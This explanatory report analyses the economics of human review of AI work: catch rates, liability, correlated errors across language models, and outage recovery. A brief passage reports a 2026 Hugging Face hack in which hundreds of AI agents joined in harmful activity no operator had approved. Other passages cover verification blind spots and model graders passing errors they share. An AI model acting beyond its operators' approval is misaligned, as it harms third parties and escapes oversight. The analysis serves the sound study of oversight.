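There are few good measurements of this, and the most encouraging comes from medicine. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. That is an 88% reduction, but misheard words are visible on the page, and omissions are harder to spot, according to the review.

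A lawyer reviewing an AI draft can look up an invented citation, but according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), nothing in the draft points to an important case that the AI left out, and the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. The catch rate for such omissions may be close to zero. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) mentions an appeal in which even non-existent cases had got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, which relied on them in its order.

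Reviewers are also poor judges of how well they are doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents. The share of defects they found varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence hardly changed. Many ran tests and inspected the output without producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. A firm therefore can't learn what share of defects its reviewers catch by asking them.

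When researchers have no measurements of the catch rate, they assume one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payments in the US food assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, and also tries 60% and 100%. It assumes that the AI flags only 80% of the errors it could detect, so reviewers who see only flagged cases would correct 64% of those errors. With a catch rate of 64%, removing review in the worked example costs others $2.24 million instead of $2.8 million.

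The catch rate also depends on how much time the firm pays for. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory:

chance of finding an error = 1 − e^(−minutes spent ÷ average minutes needed to find it)

If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a reviewer with eight minutes per case catches 80% of errors, and one with twelve seconds catches 4%.

Lijo then works out how long a reviewer should spend. In his example, an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time, and one that the reviewer catches takes ten minutes to fix. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of the drafts contain an error. If more do, the reviewer should check just enough to bring the share down to 0.85%. A better AI makes the work faster, but no more accurate until it is good enough to need no checking.

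If the firm bears only 30% of the 600 minutes, its threshold becomes 5 ÷ (180 − 10), or 2.9%. It stops checking sooner, and while it still checks, it lets through about 3.5 times as many errors. So even firms that keep their reviewers can impose an external cost. This is theory, and Lijo has tested parts of it only on AI reviewers. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when he told them that 3% of drafts had an error but 30% actually did, and in none when he told them the true rate.

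### What review costs

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, gives one of the few measured costs of checking AI work. Experts took an average of 109 minutes, costing $86, to assess an AI's work, compared with 404 minutes and $361 to do the task themselves. The graders were reading the work for the first time, so a regular reviewer would probably be faster, but the dollar figures use median wages, and experienced people cost more.

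At $86 per item, with a catch rate of 80% and a loss of $5,000 per error, review is worthwhile for society if the AI makes errors in more than 2.2% of items:

$86 ÷ (0.8 × $5,000) = 2.2%

The firm counts only 30% of the loss, so its threshold is 7.2%. If the AI's error rate is between the threshold for the full loss and 7.2%, the firm will drop a review that is worth its cost.

Some reviews are much cheaper. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At $120 an hour, that is $9, and the thresholds fall to about 0.2% and 0.75%. As AI improves, more work will fall below the threshold for society too, making it right to drop the review.

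### What decides how much the firm pays

The 30% in the example is an assumption. Even a firm that must fully compensate every victim who claims would bear only 30% of the loss if three in ten claimed. Many people will not sue over $5,000, and some never learn that an AI made the mistake. Claims are rare even in medicine, which is known for its lawsuits. In 1991, Localio and colleagues estimated from 1984 New York hospital records that about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence had filed a malpractice claim.

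Reputation makes up for some of this when the victims are customers who can leave, but much less when they are strangers. Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found in 1993 that most of what companies lost after accusations of fraud was damage to their reputation. With Eric Wehrly, they found in 2005 that companies that broke environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so almost none of the loss was reputational. An AI error that harms people outside the firm's market is more like pollution than fraud.

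Insurance can raise or lower the firm's share of the expected loss. If the premium goes up when a firm dismisses its reviewers, the firm pays for the added risk in advance. If the premium stays the same, the firm keeps what it saved on reviewers, and the insurer and its other customers pay for the extra claims.

Xu and colleagues propose using an AI agent's execution traces to set insurance premiums. Their method sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying, and scores them mainly by how hard they are to undo. It then combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim. In simulated data, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 per run under a flat price to $569. There are no real claims to test the method on yet, so they based the size of the losses on scenarios and public incidents.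 The result shows that traces can help distinguish risks with high expected losses from those with low ones, but it doesn't establish what the premiums should be.

Using the traces to decide when to intervene reduced losses, whereas accurate premiums did not. On 1,000 real traces from coding agents, intervening only when the expected saving in claims exceeded the cost of review lowered the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. But this rule counts only losses that the policyholder can claim. If the policy covered 30% of the harm in the worked example, following the rule would mean dropping the reviewers, just as the firm does.

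### When the firm cannot pay

A court cannot collect more in damages than a firm has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal scholar Steven Shavell showed that someone whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause has too little reason to be careful or to buy liability insurance.

Suppose the firm in the example has $20 million in assets and is fully liable. Its unreviewed AI now has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a single loss of $500 million, instead of making 1,000 small errors. The expected loss is still $5 million. The firm can pay at most $20 million, so its own expected loss is $200,000, or 4% of the total. Review that prevents 80% of such disasters still costs $1.5 million, but now saves the firm only $160,000. Removing the review gains the firm $1.34 million and costs others $3.84 million. Society is again $2.5 million worse off, and this time full liability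 does not give the firm enough reason to keep the review.

Governments can require firms to hold insurance or capital before they take such risks, as many do for drivers and banks. Catalini and colleagues propose financial guarantees proportional to the scale of an AI system and the harm it could do, but warn that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks at all.

### The "Trojan Horse" externality

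Catalini and colleagues extend the single firm's choice to the whole economy. Firms automate a task when AI does it for less than a worker's wage, and check the result when checking costs less than they are willing to spend. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation. The cost of checking falls much more slowly because it depends on wages, the reviewer's experience, and how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. So the range of work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check grows, and it is rational for each firm to leave that work unchecked.

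They describe two blind spots. In the economic blind spot, checking is possible but costs more than the firm will pay, as in the worked example, where review costs $1.5 million and saves the firm $1.2 million. In the structural blind spot, the check is impossible at any price, perhaps because a mistake will take years to show. Greater liability shrinks the economic blind spot by making firms willing to pay for more checks, but it can't shrink the structural one, where the firm can only accept the risk or not use the AI.

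They call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality because, unlike smoke, it looks like useful output. Code can pass every test and still contain a serious security flaw. Their formula is

externality = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × amount of AI labour

where alignment, from 0 to 1, is how closely the AI's work matches what people intended. With 100 units of AI labour, 40% of it verified and an alignment of 0.9, the result is 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6 units.

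The model explains why firms would leave too much work unchecked, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate alignment or the verified share from data, and six units of labour is not an amount of money. An unverified task may also turn out well. If the AI is reliable enough, alignment is close to 1 and the externality nearly disappears, even if nobody checks the work.

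### The case that firms already pay

The 30% is arguably far too low. Much AI work is for business customers, who can demand warranties, audits and compensation in their contracts, or a lower price if the work is unreviewed. The law also generally holds firms responsible for what their systems do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misinformed by its chatbot, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product whose maker is liable for injury, damaged property and lost personal data.

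Firms' behaviour is some evidence for this view. Xu and colleagues observe that organisations keep human sign-off so that somebody is accountable when an agent makes a costly mistake, even where sign-off removes much of the benefit of automation. Firms that expected others to bear the losses would have little reason to do this. Some firms may even review too much, if a public failure would cost them more than the harm it causes.

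This argument can hold even when the firm's share of the loss is far below 100%. In the worked example, removing review adds $4 million to the total loss and saves the firm $1.5 million, so a firm that bears more than 37.5% of the loss keeps its reviewers. At a 40% share, the marginal external cost is zero because the firm does not remove the check.

The argument is convincing for errors that are easy to trace and that harm customers who have a contract and a lawyer. It is much weaker for small losses spread over many people, for harm to strangers and for losses larger than the firm's assets. The new EU rules do not cover purely financial losses, such as a late wage payment. Contracts can also limit a firm's liability, as AI providers' disclaimers do. Nobody seems to have measured the share of losses that firms using AI bear. That would require comparing what they pay after failures with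 what all the victims lost, including those who never made a claim.

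## Expected loss when many AI systems make the same error

The calculations so far have treated each firm separately. But many firms use the same few AI models, or different models that make similar mistakes, so their systems' errors may be correlated. Errors are correlated when different systems make them on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

Correlation between failures can leave the expected loss unchanged. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. The expected total is 100 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $1 million a year, whether or not the failures are correlated. If the firms fail independently, most years have two failures or fewer. If they always fail together, an average of 99 years in 100 have no failures and the remaining year costs $100 million.

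Correlation between failures raises the expected loss only if failures cost more when they happen together than when they happen separately. When one payroll company's system goes down, its customers can switch to a rival. When fifty payroll companies' systems go down in the same week, the remaining rivals have no room for new customers, the few specialists who can repair the systems are busy, and companies that must sell assets to cover their losses find few buyers. Some joint failures cost less than separate ones, because people notice a fault sooner when it hits everyone, and one repair may fix it everywhere. An analyst therefore needs to know how the loss grows with the number of simultaneous failures before considering correlation.

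### A hundred firms that fail together

Suppose that when k firms fail in the same year, each of them loses k × $1 million. A firm that fails alone loses $1 million, but ten that fail together lose $10 million each, or $100 million in all. The total is k² × $1 million, so the expected total depends on the average of k²:

average of k² = (average of k)² + variance of k

One firm fails per year on average, so the first term is 1. The variance is

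variance of k = 100 × p(1 − p) × (1 + 99ρ)

where p is each firm's chance of failure, here 0.01, and ρ is the correlation between any two firms' failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the firms always fail together. At 0.2, once one firm has failed, the chance that any given other firm fails in the same year is about 21% instead of 1%.

| Correlation | Expected total loss per year | Expected cost that one firm imposes on the other 99 |
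|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.99 million | $9,900 |
| 0.01 | $2.97 million | $19,700 |
| 0.2 | $21.6 million | $206,000 |
| 1 | $100 million | $990,000 |

The last column is the marginal external cost of one firm's exposure. If two firms fail in the same year, each adds $1 million to the other's loss. The chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p² is the chance of a coincidence and the rest comes from shared causes. With 99 other firms,

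marginal external cost = 99 × (p² + ρp(1 − p)) × $1 million

At a correlation of 0.2, the chance that two given firms both fail is 0.0001 + 0.00198 = 0.00208. Multiplying that by 99 and by $1 million gives about $206,000.

A correlation of 0.01 doubles the external cost, though it would be hard to detect in most data. Independent failures this rare almost never coincide, so even a weak shared cause matters more than chance. Correlation also reduces how much others benefit when firms become more reliable. Halving each firm's chance of failure cuts the external cost to a quarter if failures are independent, but only to about half ($101,000) at a correlation of 0.2.

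At 0.2, the external costs of all 100 firms add up to $20.6 million. The total expected loss is $1 million higher, because the firms would lose that much even if they never made each other's failures worse. Each firm expects to lose $216,000 itself. These losses already include the external costs, so an analyst who adds the two together counts the $20.6 million twice.

### What one firm's reviewer is worth to the others

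The firms in the table have no reviewers. Suppose each hires one who stops 80% of failures, and each reviewer's misses are independent of the others'. Each firm's chance of failure falls by a factor of 5, and the chance that two given firms both fail falls by a factor of 25. One firm's exposure then costs the others about $8,200 a year instead of $206,000. The correlation between failures also drops, from 0.2 to about 0.04, because a flaw in a shared model now gets past the reviewers at some firms but not at others.

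When one firm dismisses its reviewer, the expected cost to the other 99 rises by about $33,000 a year if they all still have reviewers, and by $165,000 if none of them does. As in the earlier example of ten firms, each removal costs the other firms more than the last, so an estimate made while most firms still review their AI's work will be too low once they stop.

These amounts all depend on the made-up rule that each failing firm loses k × $1 million. If the loss per firm grew by only $100,000 for each additional failure, the external costs would be a tenth as large.

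### Dividing a joint loss among firms

Bank regulators face a similar problem, since a crisis may involve many banks and regulators want to know how much each one contributes to it. Economists have proposed two measures of this contribution that can be estimated from share prices.

Viral Acharya and colleagues, in *Measuring Systemic Risk* (2017), use the marginal expected shortfall, which is a bank's average loss on the market's worst days, for example the worst 5%. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR* (2016), instead estimate a loss that the whole financial system has only a small chance of exceeding, such as 5%. They estimate it both for times when the bank is in distress and for normal times, and the difference is the bank's contribution to systemic risk.

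To apply both measures to the 100 firms, suppose the correlation of 0.2 comes from a shared flaw that makes all of them fail about once in 500 years, and that all other failures are independent. In the year of the flaw, each firm loses $100 million, for a total of $10 billion. If that year counts as the worst case, each firm's marginal expected shortfall is $100 million. CoVaR uses the loss that the system has at most a 5% chance of exceeding, which is $10 billion if a given firm fails and $4 million if it does not. Each firm's CoVaR contribution is therefore nearly $10 billion, so these contributions, unlike the marginal expected shortfalls, do not add up to the total loss.

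Multiplying the $100 million by 1 in 500 gives $200,000, close to the marginal external cost of $206,000. The two figures are close only because each firm here does as much harm to the others as they do to it. A small firm that used the same model as everyone else, but whose failure did not make other firms' failures worse, would score high on both measures yet impose no external cost. Adrian and Brunnermeier warn that their measure does not separate the harm a bank causes from the harm it suffers along with everyone else.

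Neither measure is much use for AI yet. Banks have decades of daily share prices covering several crises, but no comparable series exists for AI failures. Share prices would also leave out losses to customers and third parties.

### How often models are wrong together

The formula for the external cost includes the correlation between AI systems' errors, and most of the available evidence on it comes from tests in which many models answer the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On another set of 12,032 questions, answered by 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more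 often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly known connection, but they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

The 60% is not the chance that two models fail together, because it covers only questions on which both have already failed. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate the two. Among cases where at least one model is wrong,

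share with the same wrong answer = share where both are wrong × share of those where the answers match

Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That rate is consistent with very different frequencies of shared error. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and at least one is wrong on 19%, so they give the same wrong answer in 1/19 × 60%, or about 3%, of the cases where at least one errs. If they err on exactly the same questions, they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases.

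Shared errors matter most when a firm uses one model to check another. Disagreement between the models alerts somebody when their errors differ, but nobody is alerted when both make the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues had models grade each other, a grader marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself. But for a patient who needs a correct diagnosis, two different wrong ones are no better than the same wrong one twice.

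Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 language models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.1%, so the actual rate was about 2.5 times as high. With only 17 such problems, the ratio could plausibly be from 1.7 to 3.4, and a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably.

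Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all the models fail at once. In the 100-firm example, a correlation of 0.2 could come from a flaw that brings down all the firms about once in 500 years, or about half of them once in 120 years. The expected loss is $21.6 million a year in both cases, because the average of k² depends only on pairs. But if serious harm begins only when more than 80 firms are down, a flaw that brings down about half of them will almost never cause it. Estimates based on pairwise correlations are therefore least reliable for the largest joint failures.

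### The effective number of independent systems

Researchers often convert a correlation into an effective number of independent systems, which is how many truly independent systems would be as reliable as the group:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The formula describes the average of several estimates. If N estimates are independent, the variance of their average is one Nth of the variance of a single estimate. If their errors are correlated, the variance shrinks less, as though there were fewer estimates. Ten systems whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.70 are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more systems hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is about 1.43 here.

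That correlation comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question and the price reflects their combined opinion. When ten copies of a small language model traded on two-answer questions, the market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy working alone (70.2%). Forty copies did no better than five. Between different small models the correlation was 0.40, so ten of them would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. All the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may make models look more alike than they are in ordinary work.

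Larger models did only a little better on a different task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time instead of the expected 0.02%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026) calculated the effective number for other panels of AI judges:

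| Source | Group | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Ten copies of one small model | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | Ten different small models | 2.2 |
| Kohli | Nine judges from seven model families | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Ten judges with downloadable weights | 3.5 |

A group with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were more accurate together than any of them was alone. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The effective number also doesn't measure how often each system fails. Ten identical systems that almost never fail have an effective number of one, but a firm would still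 prefer them to ten independent systems that fail often.

### Would different providers help?

Systems can fail together because they depend on the same supplier or because they make similar mistakes without sharing a supplier. A November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen calls the first concentration and the second correlation, according to Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026). Its example of concentration is the 2024 outage in which a faulty security update disabled about 8.5 million devices. The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It is a useful list of what could go wrong, but as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out, it does not measure how often joint failures happen or what they cost.

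The market for AI models is concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. With those shares, two randomly chosen dollars of that spending would go to the same provider about 28% of the time.

If all the firms moved to different providers, the correlation would fall by less than one might expect. Take the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured, 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models, and treat each provider as one model. The average over all pairs of firms is then

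0.28 × 0.68 + 0.72 × 0.40 = 0.48

Without any shared providers, it would still be 0.40. In other studies, the gap between related and unrelated models ranges from fairly large (0.53 versus 0.34 in *SynthAVE*) to small (0.44 versus 0.39 in Kohli's panel). Using several providers still protects firms if one provider goes offline or releases a bad update, and tests of wrong answers do not measure that benefit.

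Better models may make the problem worse. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what was left. It was more correlated between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. For the average of N models,

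variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × variance of one model ÷ N + ρ × variance of one model

Adding models reduces only the first term. The second term sets a floor, which Ross and colleagues put at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. However many of these models are used, they are therefore worth at most about two independent ones. Seven models are too few to establish a trend with capability, but Kim and colleagues found a similar trend among hundreds of models.

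A firm choosing a second model would like to know in advance whether it will fail on the same cases as the first. Tieman and Markou tried to predict this from the way models write. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed them with software like that used for zip files. If two models' answers compress much better together than apart, they share a lot of structure. On all ten tests, models with less in common shared fewer wrong answers, but the association was weak, averaging −0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1. Groups of five models picked by this method gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability. The gain is modest, but the method costs little and can be used before any failures occur.

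### From test answers to money

The 100-firm formula requires the correlation between firms' failures within a year, and none of these studies measures it. In a test, every model gets the same question at once, but firms mostly handle different cases at different times. If two lenders' models both misjudge self-employed applicants, the losses may be spread over years and thousands of people, never concentrated enough to exhaust repair crews or buyers. Errors coincide when something reaches all the models at once, such as a false news story, a new kind of attack or a change to a shared model.

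Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of many AI systems going wrong together. Hundreds of agents joined in harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. The hack shows that this can happen outside a test, but one event isn't enough to estimate how correlated agents' errors are.

Kim and colleagues come closer to real consequences by simulating hiring. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, all 20 would have rejected 0.3% of them. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20. Joint errors probably do more harm than separate ones here, because a person can usually recover from one wrong rejection but not from being rejected by every firm. The external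 cost is smaller than these figures suggest, because some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. The firms also held the same number of interviews either way, so much of what the rejected applicants lost was a transfer to those who got more interviews.

Agreement between models can also benefit everyone else. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a single asset whose true value moved from $100 to $120 and then to $90. The price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random. The models' similarity helped because they all reacted to the same accurate information.

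The researchers then gave every model false commentary saying that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. One model's trades moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% with neutral commentary. The experiment used only one asset and three runs per setting, and real markets include people who profit by betting against such mistakes. Its main lesson for estimating external costs is that the same correlation can reduce losses in ordinary times and multiply them when the shared information is wrong.

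Joint errors can become less common even when correlation rises. Begin and colleagues tested models before and after preference optimisation, which is training towards answers people prefer. In a 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75, but it also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%. By the formula p² + ρp(1 − p), the chance that two copies are both wrong fell from about 20% to 18%. In a smaller model, accuracy barely improved and the chance of a joint error rose from about 25% to 29%. When failures are rare and correlated, the external cost is roughly proportional to the correlation times the chance of failure, so a model that fails half as often is no worse for other firms unless it more than doubles the correlation.

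Test scores also give every wrong answer equal weight, although a few errors usually cause most of the damage. A usable estimate would need a record of when each firm's AI failed, which model it used, what the failure cost and whether other firms' failures made it worse. Insurers may eventually collect such data because one of their main worries about AI is accumulation risk, the danger that one cause produces claims from many customers at once.

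### How independent are human reviewers?

The example with reviewers at all 100 firms assumed that they miss different failures. If they all miss the same ones, they still stop 80% of failures, but the chance that two firms both fail drops only to a fifth of its original value instead of a twenty-fifth. One firm's exposure then costs the others about $41,000 a year instead of $8,200.

Some evidence suggests that people's errors overlap less than those of AI models. On the sentence pairs and two similar tasks, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0–5.8 independent ones, about twice the estimate for the nine models. But the correct answer in these tasks was whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so an error shared by most of them counted as correct. Kohli also drew the human answers at random from a large pool. Reviewers in the same industry have often taken the same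 courses, follow the same checklists and work under the same time pressure, which would make them more alike than random annotators.

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first is also not independent of the AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but still dropped from 82% to 45%. If many hospitals used the same AI, their radiologists would tend to repeat its mistakes on the same kinds of scan.

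Shared blind spots also change which reviewers are worth keeping. In the example of ten firms, whose reviewers each had an even chance of spotting a $1 million flaw, the expected loss was only about $1,000 per flaw because they judged independently. Suppose instead that on 40% of flaws all ten reach the same verdict, as if one person had decided, and that they judge the rest independently. They now all miss a flaw with a chance of

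0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.001 ≈ 20%

and the expected loss is about $200,000. An eleventh reviewer of the same kind would reduce it by only about $300, but one whose errors had nothing to do with the others' would halve it, saving outsiders $100,000 per flaw.

The reviewers who most benefit everyone else may be those who work differently from the rest, for instance by forming an opinion before looking at the AI's. Researchers could test how independent reviewers are of one another by planting the same errors at several firms and comparing which ones each firm's reviewers miss, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

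## What the ability to recover is worth during an outage

During an AI outage, an organization depends on its recovery capacity, meaning the staff, skills and procedures that keep work going or restore it. Reviewers can't help then, because there is no AI output to review. On most days the recovery staff add nothing that the AI doesn't, so cutting them is an obvious way to save money.

The loss from an outage is the value of the output lost in each hour, added up until service returns. If that value is steady, and people can keep a steady share of the work going by hand, then

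outage loss = value of output per hour × (1 − share kept going) × hours until service returns

Recovery capacity raises the share kept going and reduces the number of hours. Its yearly value is

yearly value = outages per year × loss avoided per outage − yearly cost of keeping the capacity

Output counts in full only if it is never made up. If a firm makes up half of the missed work the following week, its loss is about half of what the formula gives, plus the cost of any overtime.

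### One firm

Suppose a firm loses $1 million an hour when its AI systems are down and has a 12-hour outage once every two years. Without any recovery capacity, each outage costs $12 million, or an average of $6 million a year. Staff who can keep 40% of the work going save $4.8 million per outage, or $2.4 million a year. If retaining them costs $1.5 million a year, their net value is $0.9 million a year.

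The same staff might also restore service in 9 hours instead of 12. The loss would then be $1 million × 0.6 × 9, or $5.4 million, which is $6.6 million less than with no capacity. Estimating the two effects separately and adding them would give a saving of $7.8 million, which is too high because it includes savings from manual work during three hours when the AI would already be running again.

These values are proportional to the frequency of outages. With one outage every ten years, the staff who keep 40% of the work going would be worth only $480,000 a year, and the firm would be right to let them go. Few firms have had enough long outages to know which rate applies to them.

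The $1 million an hour used so far includes everyone's losses. If the firm bears 30% of them, the staff save the firm $720,000 a year and other people $1.68 million. Dismissing the staff would gain the firm $780,000 a year but leave society $900,000 a year worse off.

### A hundred firms with a shared pool

Few firms employ everybody they would need in a long outage. They count on contractors, suppliers' engineers and former employees, who also help other firms. Suppose 100 firms like the one above share a pool of specialists, to which each contributes a few people. One firm cuts its contribution, and everyone's outages last 0.1 hour longer. If nobody can do the work by hand in the meantime, this costs each firm

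0.5 outages a year × 0.1 hour × $1 million = $50,000 a year

The firm that made the cut loses $50,000 a year, and the other 99 firms together lose $4.95 million. If the cut saves $200,000 in salaries, the firm that made it comes out ahead.

If 20 firms make the same cut and the delays add up, outages last two hours longer and every firm loses $1 million a year, including the 20 that each saved $200,000. None of the 20 would gain by reversing its cut on its own, since that would cost the firm $200,000 and return $50,000. The combined delay may exceed two hours if all the firms are down at once and specialists have to choose whom to help first.

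The first firm's cut adds six minutes to outages whose lengths vary by hours, so nobody would notice it in the data. If the standard deviation is four hours, detecting the difference reliably would take about 25,000 outages with each size of specialist pool. An estimate of this cost therefore has to come from drills or from a model of how the specialists spend their time.

### How electricity economists value an outage

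Economists who study electricity have worked on a similar problem for decades. They use the term *value of lost load* for the value of a unit of electricity that customers wanted but couldn't get. Planners use this value to decide how much spare generating capacity is worth paying for.

Surveys are one way to estimate what it is worth to recover from an outage. In a 2013 survey-based study for the British government and the energy regulator, the consultancy London Economics valued lost electricity at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour for households and small businesses at peak times on winter weekdays. That was roughly a hundred times what households paid for electricity. The price of a service is therefore a poor guide to the cost of losing it, and there is no reason to expect AI subscriptions to be different. A well-known weakness of surveys is that people demand much more money to accept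 an outage than they would pay to avoid the same one.

Researchers can instead infer the value from what customers do, as Benjamin Bental and Abraham Ravid did in 1982 with firms' purchases of backup generators. If a firm pays $100 a year for each kilowatt of backup and expects ten hours of outages a year, it must value the electricity at no less than $10 per kilowatt-hour. By the same logic, a firm that spends $80,000 a year on a clerk it needs only during outages, which average six hours a year, must value the clerk's work at over $13,000 an hour. But a firm buys backup to protect itself, so this method would miss the external cost, which is the loss to everyone else. Surveys can cover it if researchers also question the firm's customers.

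Electricity research also shows that a flat hourly rate can mislead. Michael Sullivan, Josh Schellenberg and Marshall Blundell combined 34 surveys of US electricity customers in 2015. They estimated that a medium or large business lost about $13,000 from a momentary interruption, $18,000 from one hour, $39,000 from four hours and $84,000 from eight. Much of the cost of a short outage comes at the start, when machines stop and work in progress spoils. Restoring power after one hour instead of four therefore shortens the outage by three quarters but reduces its cost by only a little over half. An AI outage may also have costs at the start, for example when an agent stops halfway through moving a customer's records.

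The methods apply to AI better than the numbers do. A megawatt-hour is the same product everywhere, but an hour without AI could mean late marketing emails at one firm and missed diagnoses at another, so each use needs its own estimate.

### What recent outages cost

The real outages described here are evidence of how much an outage can cost and how much depends on recovery, but not of how often AI will cause one. They began with faulty updates, configuration changes and network equipment, not with weakened oversight of AI. Malackowski (2026), in *Viewpoint*, notes that officials ruled out AI as a cause of the US flight grounding in November 2026.

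Most of the published figures come from companies that serve insurers. Parametrix monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates direct losses (lost revenue and extra expenses) from the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 by combining this monitoring with experience of business interruption losses. Its *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) does something similar for the failure of Amazon's cloud service AWS on 20 October 2025. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, estimates what insurers will pay. Cybersecurity Dive reports CyberCube's range for CrowdStrike, and Cappelletti (2024), in *CrowdStrike Disruption*, quotes a much higher figure from the rating agency Fitch.

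*Ground Stop Could Cost Airlines $345 Million* (Ryan, 2026) reports a forecast by the investment research firm Bernstein of the earnings airlines would lose from the flight grounding. *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost ‘Billions of Dollars,’ Duffy Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the US transportation secretary, who offered no method for the estimate. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) attributes a figure for a November 2025 outage to "industry assessments".

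| Outage | Estimated loss | Kind of loss | Whose loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $5.4 billion | Economic | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft | Parametrix |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $0.54–1.08 billion | Insured | The same companies | Parametrix |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $0.4–1.5 billion | Insured | Cyber insurance market | Cybersecurity Dive |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $5–9 billion | Insured | Worldwide | Cappelletti |
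| AWS, October 2025 | $500–650 million | Economic | US companies | Parametrix |
| AWS, October 2025 | $38–581 million | Insured | Worldwide | CyberCube |
| Unnamed provider, November 2025 | $5–15 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Rosanes |
| US flights, November 2026 | $270–430 million | Economic | Four largest US airlines | Ryan |
| US flights, November 2026 | "Billions" | Economic | US economy | Claims Journal |

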